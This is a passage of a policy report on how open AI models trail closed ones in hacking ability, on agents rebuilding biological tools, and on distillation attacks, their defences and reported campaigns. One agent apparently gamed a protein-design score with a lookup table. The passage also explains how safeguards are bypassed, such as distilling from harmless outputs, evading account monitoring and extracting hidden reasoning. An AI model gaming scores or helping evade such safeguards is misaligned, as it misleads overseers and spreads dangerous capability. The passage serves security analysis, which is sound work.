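AISI put the lag in general ability at four to eight months in December 2025, using other organisations' data. The four-month figure comes from tests in mathematics, coding and reasoning. The eight-month figure, which AISI treats as an upper bound, comes from tests of how long a task a model can complete. AISI suggests the figures may differ because developers that aren't in the lead train harder for well-known benchmarks, or because open models struggle more with long tasks. GLM-5.2's hacking results fit this pattern, because it lagged further in the 32-step attack than on the short tasks.

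AISI found that the general gap between open and closed models narrowed over the year and a half up to January 2025, and that whether it has narrowed or widened since then depends on the tests used. Distillation from closed models may partly explain the narrowing. The July hacking study doesn't predict whether open models will quickly match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October, far outscored Kimi K3 on Moonshot's own hacking test, so the July estimates may already be out of date.

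All these figures measure the lag between the best closed models and the best open ones, so they don't apply to every closed model. The developer of the most capable model gains the full lag by withholding it, but a developer whose new model is only as good as existing open models gains no delay.

### What defenders can do with a few months

On this view, withholding weights gives defenders time. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between when defenders know about an ability and when attackers can use it in practice. During that period, software companies can fix flaws and governments can prepare. AISI adds that the benefit goes to defenders with access to the most capable closed systems, so a developer that gives very few defenders access wastes part of that time.

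Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated attacks, and GPT-5.5 was the second, according to AISI. Both models appeared in April 2026. Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot planned to publish by July 27, completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The delay between a closed model that could complete it at all and an open one was therefore three to four months. The delay was longer for a model that could complete it reliably. Kimi K3's single success is also weak evidence, compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

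Now suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 company networks are open to this kind of attack when the closed model appears. Each month, their owners secure a share p of those that are still vulnerable. If an open model with the same ability arrives after L months, 1,000 × (1 − p)^L networks are still vulnerable on that day:

| Share secured each month | Still vulnerable after 4 months | After 7 months | After 10 months |
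|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2% | 922 | 868 | 817 |
| 20% | 410 | 210 | 107 |
| 40% | 130 | 28 | 6 |

If the developer had published the weights immediately, all 1,000 networks would have been exposed from the first day. Measured in network-months of exposure, withholding prevents a share 1 − (1 − p)^L of the total, where p is the share of the remaining vulnerable networks that defenders secure each month and L is the lag in months. At 20% a month, a ten-month lag prevents 89% of the exposure and a four-month lag prevents 59%. Defenders can make up most of the difference by working faster. If they secure 40% a month, 130 networks are still vulnerable after four months, compared with 107 after ten months at the slower pace.

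If the owners do nothing until attacks begin, withholding the weights delays the harm but doesn't reduce it. Defences that depend on construction or public health may progress by only 2% a month, in which case a four-month lag prevents about 8% of the exposure.

Jailbreaks and hosted fine-tuning shorten the delay for some attackers. If a share f of attackers have a compliant version of the closed model throughout the lag, withholding prevents (1 − f) × (1 − (1 − p)^L) of the exposure. With f at 40%, p at 20% and a lag L of four months, withholding prevents 35%.

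The calculation assumes that owners work at the same pace whether or not the weights are public. Publication might speed them up by giving every defender the model or by alarming them, but it might also leave them no time to react. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has already urged organisations to strengthen their basic security and use AI in their defences, and AISI sees the short lag as a reason to follow that advice now.

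### Rebuilding a tool nobody released

If a withheld model is small and its developer has described it in a paper, attackers may be able to build their own version instead of waiting for another company to publish an equivalent. This matters most for specialised biological tools, which are much cheaper to train than frontier language models. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) explains that some developers hold back details of such tools to protect their commercial value or to limit misuse. Controls on who may use a tool are much less effective if outsiders can reconstruct it.

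*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur et al., 2026), a study by AISI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested this with four AI coding agents. Two ran on closed models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and two on open models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T. The researchers also tried Claude Fable 5, but it refused. Each agent had 12 hours, one modest GPU, suitable training data and no internet connection. It received either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing a tool, and had three attempts under each condition.

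The agents tried to rebuild one function of each of three tools. ProteinMPNN proposes amino acid sequences that should fold into a given shape, and RFdiffusion3 generates new protein structures. Both are public. The third, which the researchers don't name, designs molecules, and its developer has released neither the code nor the weights. The score, called fidelity, is the rebuilt tool's result on one test as a percentage of the original's:

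| Tool | Average fidelity, abstract only | Average fidelity, full paper | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed molecular design tool (closed) | 100.9% | 99.8% | $12.73 |
| ProteinMPNN (open) | 84.5% | 92.2% | $19.22 |
| RFdiffusion3 (open) | No clear reproduction | No clear reproduction | $31.24 |

Claude Opus 5 did best on ProteinMPNN, with 112.5% of the original's score in one attempt. Muthupandiyan and colleagues don't conclude that it built a better tool, because the agent was aiming at a single score. Kimi K3, an open model, reached 97.7%, so a determined person wouldn't necessarily need any AI company's cooperation.

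Such scores can be misleading, as the results for RFdiffusion3 show. GPT-5.6 Sol scored up to 105% by returning known protein structures from a lookup table instead of training a model to generate new ones. The best attempts by Claude Opus 5 scored about 60%, but almost none of the resulting proteins contained a sheet-like structure that is common in nature. Twelve hours may have been too short, since RFdiffusion3's own published training code scored zero when the researchers ran it under the same limits, while ProteinMPNN's code reached 89%. Someone with more time and hardware might do better.

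The test of the molecular design tool counted only how many of the generated molecules were chemically valid, not whether they would do anything useful, and all four agents scored close to the maximum. This limits what can be learned from the case that should have been the most informative, since the tool's developer actually withheld it. The ProteinMPNN test is more demanding, but the agents may have remembered parts of the tool from their training. An AI judge found signs of such recall in 17 of the 24 attempts on ProteinMPNN, compared with 3 of 24 on the molecular design tool. The question is still open for a new and demanding tool that its developer has kept private.

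Even so, the study suggests that the expertise needed to rebuild a tool is falling. Muthupandiyan and colleagues mention that retraining AlphaFold2, which predicts protein structures, took dozens of academics. GovAI notes that biosecurity specialists originally distinguished the risk from chatbots, which help novices, from the risk from biological models, which extend what experts can do. Coding agents weaken that distinction, since someone who lacks the expertise to build a biological model can ask an agent to build one.

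Withholding details of the method gave limited protection in these tests. Access to the full paper instead of the abstract raised average fidelity on ProteinMPNN by only 7.7 percentage points and made no consistent difference elsewhere. Restricting data may work better, because the researchers supplied it in every attempt and an outsider might not be able to get it. They recommend more work on restricting access to sensitive data.

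A frontier language model is still hard to rebuild from its documentation, because training one takes far more computing power than these agents had.

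## Distillation experiments: what a copy gains from a guarded model

Imitating a closed model is much cheaper than rebuilding it, because anyone with an account can save its responses and train another model on them. In the most detailed experiment on harmful ability, training an open model on harmless responses from a Claude model narrowed the performance gap between them by about 40% on tasks related to chemical weapons.

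### How distillation works

Distillation is fine-tuning on examples that another model wrote. The person training the student sends a list of prompts to the teacher, saves the responses and fine-tunes the student on the pairs. For N pairs, each with a prompt x and a response y, the student's loss is

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's response.

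In the technique's original form, the student also learned from the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives one next word a 70% chance, another 20% and a third 10%, a student that receives all three figures learns from a single example how likely each alternative was. Customers usually see only the word the teacher picked. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that many providers now restrict access to the probabilities because of the risk of copying.

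A student model can learn from the teacher's text alone. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov et al., 2026) proves that training on text sampled from the teacher pushes the student, on average, in the same direction as training on the teacher's full probabilities. Each sample is a noisier signal, so the student needs more text.

The most useful text for training a student model is a reasoning trace, the working that some models write out before their final answer, because it shows how to break a problem into steps. Partly for this reason, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show customers a summary instead of the full trace.

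### What happens to the safeguards

The student doesn't inherit the system-level safeguards around the teacher. It could learn to refuse harmful requests, but only if the training data contains refusals. The person training the student chooses the prompts, can delete any refusals, and decides whether to add safety training.

Distillation can also accidentally weaken the refusals of a student that already refuses harmful requests. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled larger safety-trained models into three safety-trained students with 2 to 3 billion weights. They used Dolly, the harmless dataset that had also weakened GPT-3.5's refusals. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the success rate rose from 12% to 40% for the Llama student, from 18% to 31% for Qwen and from 12% to 20% for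 Gemma.

Fine-tuning the Qwen student on the same data without a teacher did about as much damage (32%), so distillation wasn't the only cause, though fine-tuning did less damage to the Llama student (23%). The format of the training text also mattered. Qwen's refusals hardly changed when Budathoki and colleagues left out the markers that separate turns in a conversation.

Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, report a more dramatic result that is harder to interpret. For about $12, they trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model on 25,000 harmless responses from a medical model, Meditron-7B. The Llama model gave unsafe responses to 46% of 50 harmful prompts before the training and 86% after it. But Meditron gave unsafe responses to 66%, so it was not well guarded. The training also made the Llama model's answers to ordinary medical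 questions less similar in meaning to Meditron's (BERTScore, a measure of similarity, fell from 0.50 to 0.42). The training clearly weakened the Llama model's safeguards, but there is little sign that it passed on Meditron's medical ability.

### Harmful ability from harmless responses

Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, tested directly whether ability transfers. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, whose models served as the main teachers. The team wrote prompts in a harmless field close to the harmful one, collected responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fine-tuned four open models with 8 to 72 billion weights. They started with versions whose refusals others had already removed, so the experiment measured the students' ability rather than their tendency to refuse.

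The team also screened out topics that might directly help someone make a weapon, so a filter that blocked only dangerous requests would have let the whole dataset through. In the main experiment, the dataset contained about 5,000 responses and 9.7 million tokens. At an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens, that much text would cost about $146, plus the cost of training the student.

The result was hard to measure because one wrong detail can make a long technical procedure useless. An earlier method counted how many expected technical terms a response contained, but it detected only 10.5% of the mistakes that Kaunismaa and colleagues planted in good responses. They replaced it with an AI judge that compares each part of a response with reference responses from strong models and gives a score from 0 to 8, where 4 means equal to the references. The judge detected about half of the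 planted mistakes.

The team then asked human experts to judge 120 pairs of responses on four of the eight tasks. The comparison-based score agreed with the experts' choice 88% of the time, and the term count agreed 75% of the time. Choosing the longer response agreed 72% of the time, so the researchers also controlled for length in nearly all their experiments. The comparison-based score is clearly better than the term count, but it still misses many serious mistakes and may overrate the student models.

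### How much of the gap the students closed

The researchers report their results as performance gap recovered (PGR). Burns and colleagues introduced this measure in 2023 for experiments in which a weak model supervises a stronger one, according to *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025). For distillation, the formula is

PGR = (F − W) / (S − W)

where W is the open model's score before training, F is its score afterwards and S is the strong model's score. Suppose the open model scores 2, the strong model 6 and the fine-tuned model 3.6. The training has then recovered (3.6 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 40% of the gap. A PGR of zero means no improvement, and 100% means that the student has caught up.

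The percentage depends on the comparison model. If the strong model had scored 8, the same student would have recovered only 1.6 / 6 = 27% of the gap. A PGR of 40% also doesn't mean that someone following the student's instructions is 40% as likely to succeed.

Averaged over the eight tasks, Llama 3.3 70B recovered 38.8% of its gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the smallest student, Llama 3.1 8B, recovered 24.7%. The old term count would have given 61.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. Training on open textbooks or on the student's own responses brought little improvement or made the student worse, so the students gained something from Claude that they couldn't get from either source. Neither comparison used a strong open model as the teacher, so the experiment doesn't show how much an attacker would lose by avoiding closed models.

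When the team checked its method on a set of harmless procedures, instructions that experts had published and verified scored 4.6, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 2.6 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.8. A student that started at Llama's score and closed 38.8% of the gap to Claude's would score about 1.5, almost double its starting score but still far below the experts' instructions.

### What strengthened or weakened the effect

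The researchers varied the teacher, the data and the safeguards, mostly with Llama 3.3 70B as the student:

| Training data | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Harmless responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (main experiment) | 38.8% |
| Harmless responses from Claude 4 Opus, a stronger teacher | 71.1% |
| Harmful responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.9% |
| Harmless responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, collected by a similar method to the harmful ones | 33.7% |
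| Harmless responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet about biology | 16.9% |

A better teacher made the largest difference. The attacker needed no new technique to get from 38.8% to 71.1%, because Anthropic had released a better model. The 71.1% is relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though. Claude 4 Opus probably scored higher, and if so, the student recovered a smaller share of its gap to that model.

More data also helped. Performance on some tasks kept improving up to 10,000 examples, while on others it stopped improving at about 500. In a later presentation, Kaunismaa and colleagues said that roughly 1,000 examples were enough for a significant gain.

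The students learned much less from data in more distant fields, even though the responses had a similar length and layout. This is good evidence that they learned more than Claude's style. It also suggests that a provider could restrict a fairly narrow group of harmless subjects, though the restrictions would hurt honest users in those subjects.

If the safeguards hold, an attacker can train the copy only on harmless responses, which recovers 33.7% of the gap, compared with 50.9% for harmful responses. The safeguards therefore reduce the transfer of ability by only about a third.

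Stricter safeguards didn't help much more. The researchers also tried a Claude system with strong classifiers, which had withstood thousands of hours of jailbreak attempts. It refused 99.92% of their original harmless questions, so it would have been almost useless to honest specialists in that field. They then collected 4,035 of its responses to harmless questions on other topics. The student trained on these responses recovered 49.0% of the gap, compared with 47.2% using data from a similar Claude model without the classifiers.

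The students learned unevenly. On one task, Llama 3.3 70B never produced a key piece of correct information before training but produced it in 11% of responses afterwards. On another, the share fell from 23% to zero. These figures come from only 40 responses per task, but they suggest that distillation can teach a model new facts and overwrite old ones.

Kaunismaa and colleagues tested only one kind of weapon. They list biology as an open question, since tasks there may depend more on specific knowledge than on general technique. If so, a copy might gain less from harmless data, because models in *Deep Ignorance* couldn't easily regain knowledge that their developers had filtered out.

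### Why further training adds to distillation

After distillation, an attacker can train the copy further with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which needs no teacher. Many developers also use reinforcement learning after a first round of training on examples.

Javaheri and colleagues compared the two methods on open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The teacher was usually a 14-billion-weight Qwen model. They tested the students on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and on Minerva Math and MATH500, which contain harder competition problems. The table gives average accuracy for the models that went through both kinds of training:

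| Student | Before training | Distillation only | Reinforcement learning only | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 24.3% | 35.8% | 40.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 34.5% | 61.1% | 64.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 64.5% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 10.6% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% |

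The combination scored highest every time. It beat reinforcement learning alone by more than 6 points for the Llama and Gemma students. For the Qwen students, the advantage was only 0.5 to 1.3 points, which could be due to chance.

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen correct solutions that the student sometimes finds, and distillation can help the student find them more often. If a student solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, it has about a 1% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, so reinforcement learning usually has nothing to reinforce. If distillation raises the success rate to 5%, that chance rises to about 40%.

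Distillation has this effect because its loss penalises the student heavily for giving a low probability to anything the teacher is likely to write. The student therefore gives some probability to many kinds of solution, including some that it can't carry out correctly. Reinforcement learning then shifts probability towards the ones that work. In the experiments, distillation raised the share of problems that a student could solve within many attempts by more than reinforcement learning did, even where the distilled student was less accurate on the first attempt.

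### Spoiling the text for students

A provider can try to make its responses useful to customers but bad as training data. The best-known method is antidistillation sampling, which Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, designed for reasoning traces. The provider keeps a small model as a stand-in for the unknown student. Before the teacher picks each word, the provider estimates how much learning that word would harm the stand-in's performance on a chosen test. It then raises the probability of the more harmful words:

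new probability ∝ exp(log p / τ + λΔ)

Here p is the teacher's original probability for the word, τ is a setting that controls randomness, Δ is the estimated harm to the stand-in and λ is the strength of the defence. Suppose τ is 1 and the teacher is choosing between two words with original probabilities of 60% and 40%. If λΔ is 0 for the first and 1 for the second, their probabilities become 36% and 64%. Both words were plausible, but the teacher now more often picks the one with the greater estimated harm to the stand-in.

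This works to some extent, but it also makes the teacher worse. In Savani and colleagues' experiments, a 7-billion-weight teacher still answered 70% of GSM8K problems correctly, while training on its traces made a 3-billion-weight student perform worse than it would have without them. When the researchers instead made the teacher's word choices more random, its accuracy had to fall to 20% before the student's performance dropped as far.

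Those tests assumed that the attacker uses the text as it arrives. Libon and colleagues found that simple clean-up recovered much of what the student had lost. With twice as many requests to the teacher, students recovered almost fully at the three weakest of the five settings tested. In *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), students gave more weight to the most useful examples, which raised their accuracy against leading defences by roughly 50% compared with the usual tests.

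### A defence that seems to fail later

Javaheri and colleagues added reinforcement learning to the test. They distilled a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen teacher into a student with 0.5 billion weights, using three strengths of antidistillation sampling. The student's average accuracy on the three benchmarks was:

| Training text | Teacher's relative loss of accuracy | Student before reinforcement learning | Student after it |
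|---|---|---|---|
| None (no distillation) | – | 24.3% | 40.3% |
| Teacher without the defence | 0% | 38.0% | 40.6% |
| Teacher with a low setting | 10% | 34.9% | 40.8% |
| Teacher with a mild setting | 30% | 30.7% | 41.3% |
| Teacher with a high setting | 86% | 13.1% | 34.3% |

In tests straight after distillation, the mild setting cut the student's gain by more than half, but the difference disappeared after reinforcement learning. The student probably still learned useful approaches from the spoiled traces, and practice on checkable problems corrected the bad habits it had also picked up.

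However, the averages may also reflect how little advantage distillation gave students, which left the defence very little to protect. Reinforcement learning without any distillation reached 40.3%, almost the same as with the undefended teacher. The best evidence for Javaheri and colleagues' reading is the Minerva Math score, where distillation did add about 2.5 points and students kept nearly all of that gain under the low and mild settings.

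A second test, with Llama 3.2 3B, gave the opposite result. A student with no teacher had a final score of 24.3%. Distillation from an undefended teacher raised this to 27.9%, but students of the defended teacher scored only 22.3% and 21.4%. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the defence may just have produced a worse teacher. Even so, it worked in the test where the attacker had more to gain. The claim in their paper's title is therefore too strong for antidistillation sampling, but their advice to test defences after further training is sound.

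Their case against reasoning summaries is stronger. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on material derived from the summaries and final answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6 give to ordinary customers. For comparison, they used full traces of the Claude and GPT models' hidden reasoning, which researchers had recovered from commercial services. After reinforcement learning, students trained on the summary-based material did about as well on the harder benchmarks as students trained on the full traces.

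These experiments were all far below frontier scale. The students that went through both stages had at most 3 billion weights, about a thousandth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the researchers tested only mathematics. They also avoided using the providers' most capable models as teachers. Combining distillation with reinforcement learning probably works at larger scales too, since developers already do it, but nobody has shown that these defences fail in the same way at those scales.

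Newer defences are designed to damage the teacher's text less. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) criticises antidistillation sampling for leaving visible flaws, such as reasoning that switches language in response to an English question. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) proposes changing the style of the traces instead, and reports that students still did worse on GSM8K after a paraphrasing program had rewritten the traces. Any such defence is difficult because an explanation clear enough to teach a person will usually teach a student model too.

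### What the attacker ends up with

Distillation improves a model the attacker already controls, but it gives the attacker no control over the teacher. In the experiment by Kaunismaa and colleagues, the student was also clearly weaker than its teacher on most tasks.

Even a partial transfer shortens the delay created by withholding weights. Suppose ability grows steadily and the best open model is four months behind the best closed one. If distillation recovers 40% of the gap, the lag falls to 2.4 months. In the earlier example, where defenders secure 20% of the remaining vulnerable networks each month, withholding the weights would then prevent about 41% of the exposure instead of 59%. This estimate is rough because it applies a result from chemistry to hacking and ignores the time distillation takes.

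The loss would probably be smaller for a closed model that is only slightly ahead of open ones, because an attacker could use a strong open model as the teacher instead.

Distillation is hard to detect because the individual requests can be harmless. Kaunismaa and colleagues wrote that the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind covered attacks on a company's own model but not the use of its responses to improve another model. Anthropic now aims one of Claude Fable 5's classifiers at distillation, so that criticism is partly out of date. Kaunismaa and colleagues also suggested identity checks and vetted access to sensitive scientific abilities, and advised developers of open models to test before release how much their models could gain from training on the responses of the best closed models.

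Javaheri and colleagues would prefer that providers examine related requests together. Account-level monitoring can reveal a hidden code in fine-tuning data for much the same reason. A few thousand questions on one narrow subject from one new customer might stand out, but they would be much harder to spot if the attacker spread them over many accounts, as providers say has happened in real distillation campaigns.

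## Distillation campaigns reported by providers

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, more than 3,000 times the number of responses in the chemistry experiment. Anthropic and OpenAI have since reported larger or more sophisticated campaigns. Their reports show that a provider can detect distillation, but often only after weeks of copying. Outsiders can't inspect the providers' logs, and nobody has measured how much the copied text improved the models trained on it.

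### Anthropic's accusations

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes the exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through proxy services that resell it.

| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
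| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of responses, censorship-safe versions of sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and tool use |

DeepSeek is the best known of the three but accounts for less than 1% of the total. In some requests, though, it went beyond imitation by having Claude grade responses against a set of criteria. A developer can use such grades as the reward signal in reinforcement learning.

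The average account made about 670 exchanges, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Individual prompts also looked harmless, such as Anthropic's example of a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning. Repetition exposed the campaigns, as hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on one prompt.

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other firms. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

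*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a later, larger case. In a letter to US lawmakers, Anthropic said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. That is 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 a day per account. By September, Anthropic had described campaigns by seven Chinese labs, according to a news story on the website of the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one distillation case involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class, the company's most capable.

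### OpenAI's two reports

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes a campaign that targeted its models' hidden reasoning. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing protected reasoning in readable form, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its databases. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that the activity began at a low level on July 1 and reached 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25. By July 28, when OpenAI shut the operation down, the number of suspicious users had grown to 15,000. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but wasn't sure that the rest was related.

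In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* set out why the company protects hidden reasoning. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the results of an experiment with two students that started from the same model. The teacher was a model of the same class as OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra, working on programming and defensive security tasks. One student trained on the teacher's exact reasoning and the other on the summaries that customers see. Both then had a little reinforcement learning. OpenAI tested them on two hacking benchmarks, letting them use up to about 520,000 tokens:

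| Benchmark | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on exact reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6% | 38.4% |

The result depended on how long the students' attempts could be. After reinforcement learning, with a limit of about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench, compared with 13.6% for the student trained on exact reasoning. Training on exact reasoning may mainly teach a student to use a long attempt well.

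Anthropic found a similar gap in coding. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on a Chinese financial news site, reports that a student model trained on full reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%.

These results qualify what Javaheri and colleagues found with small student models in mathematics, where summaries were about as useful as full traces. In OpenAI's test, exact reasoning still had an advantage at the highest limit, so hiding it seems to offer some protection. But the students trained on summaries also reached respectable scores, using material that any customer can collect. OpenAI would need a third student with no teacher to find out how much the summaries contributed.

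### Can anyone check the accusations?

The evidence is in logs that only the AI developers and the cloud companies hosting their models can see. Anthropic listed the kinds of evidence it had used but didn't publish the records. Johnson points out that OpenAI cited no technical evidence for naming Moonshot and said it was withholding further information for security reasons. This explanation is reasonable, since details could help the next campaign avoid detection, but withholding them would also hide a mistake.

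The accusers have a commercial interest, because the companies they accuse offer cheap or free alternatives to their products. They also want government help. Anthropic argued in its February post that its findings strengthened the case for restricting chip exports to China. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both pressed the US government to act, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that technology could also solve the problem.

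Distillation is an ordinary practice, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers routinely distil their own models into smaller ones. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fortune*, placed Anthropic's accusations in a long debate about the line between fraud and standard industry practice. Anthropic's complaint is about false accounts, forbidden uses and access from barred regions, so it can be justified even if the copied text made little difference to the resulting models.

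It is also hard to tell who was behind a given request. Uren describes a grey market where professors, students, programmers and hobbyists in China buy access to Claude, sometimes for 70% to 90% less than the official price. Some resellers keep prices down by selling their customers' prompts and responses to model developers. Anthropic says that one proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones. A count of suspicious exchanges could therefore include ordinary customers' work, or leave out exchanges whose logs a developer bought later.

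The accusations have some outside support. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that three US security agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in September. The agencies may have had their own intelligence, but they probably also relied on the providers. According to 许, Anthropic acted on its claims by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers, which lost it meaningful revenue, although it also had a lead to protect.

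Several providers and the US government describe large-scale copying, so the claim that it happened is well supported. The evidence for each named company's role is weaker. It is better for the three companies named in Anthropic's February post than for Moonshot's part in the July campaign.

### How much text did they collect?

Anthropic counted exchanges, but the amount of training data also depends on their length. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI. He put the total for the 16 million exchanges at 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,400 to 25,000 per exchange. Coding agents, which handle long files, could plausibly use that much. In the chemistry experiment, by contrast, the average response had about 1,900 tokens.

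The table multiplies the reported exchanges by three possible lengths:

| Company | 2,000 tokens each | 10,000 tokens each | 25,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.3 billion | 1.5 billion | 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | 6.8 billion | 34 billion | 85 billion |
| MiniMax | 26 billion | 130 billion | 325 billion |
| Alibaba | 58 billion | 288 billion | 720 billion |

The higher figures may overstate how much useful material there is, because a coding agent often resends much of the same text with each request. The US agencies spoke only of "billions of tokens" from millions of requests.

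CNAS compares Lambert's estimate with the 6.4 billion tokens that the research group Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 on examples. It writes that the copied text would exceed this by orders of magnitude even if it were split among the three companies. Anthropic's breakdown doesn't support that. DeepSeek's share is below 6.4 billion tokens in every column. In the two right-hand columns, Moonshot's share is 5 to 13 times that figure, and MiniMax's is 20 to 51 times.

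The text was probably cheap to collect. At an illustrative $15 per million tokens, 130 billion tokens would cost about $2 million, and a grey-market discount of 70% to 90% would reduce that to between $200,000 and $600,000. CNAS estimates that a frontier training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

### How much did it help?

The US government has made the strongest claims. Its agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' strategy for developing models, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Anthropic said in February that the companies' advances depended "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models.

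CNAS infers from the companies' behaviour that distillation benefits them greatly. It says well-funded firms in a fiercely competitive market would be making a remarkable mistake if distillation weren't helping them much. It adds that Chinese researchers have spoken of a reliance on shortcuts, that Epoch AI found benchmark gains in publicly available distilled models, and that China's industry for selling expert training data is less developed.

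The argument from behaviour is weak if distillation costs as little as the estimate suggests, because a company with a training budget in the hundreds of millions would sensibly spend $2 million even on a small improvement.

CNAS also explains why the benefit is hard to measure. A researcher would have to train the same Chinese model twice, once with the copied data and once without, but outsiders have neither the model nor the data and couldn't afford the runs. Comparing finished models doesn't isolate the benefit either. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and coding, which may be either because those abilities are easier to copy or because Chinese developers prioritized them.

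Distillation has had mixed results in controlled experiments. It closed a good part of the gap to Claude in the chemistry experiment, but it added very little to reinforcement learning for the Qwen students that Javaheri and colleagues trained in mathematics. Distillation could therefore have helped these companies substantially, but no published evidence shows that it was the main source of their progress.

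Uncertainty about how much distillation helps also affects estimates of how far open models trail closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute based its July estimate of the lag in hacking ability on models from DeepSeek and Z.AI. Both companies are on the US agencies' list, so the estimate already reflects any gains they had made from distillation. The lag could grow if providers' defences improve, but nobody knows by how much.

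### Do distilled models lack safeguards?

Providers describe distillation as a safety problem as well as a commercial one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, says in *Adversarial Distillation* that distilled models keep strong coding abilities while learning "little, if any" of the teacher's safety training. The Forum dated the brief February 23, 2026, the day Anthropic published its accusations. The brief cites no test of the accused companies' models.

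Anthropic's claim about safeguards on distilled models has become more careful. In February it warned of dangerous capabilities spreading "with many protections stripped out entirely". By October it was saying, in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), that companies had released distilled models without proportionally robust safeguards, and it gave Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) as its example.

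Published tests support the later wording better than the earlier one. DeepSeek's R1 refused almost all harmful requests until FAR.AI tampered with it, but the safeguards of DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3 barely hindered hacking tests. Moonshot took some precautions with Kimi K3.1 Pro, as did Z.AI with GLM-5.3.

Distillation makes a model more capable, but none of these tests shows that it caused the weaknesses, since a company could build an equally unguarded model without copying anyone.

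### Detection and its delays

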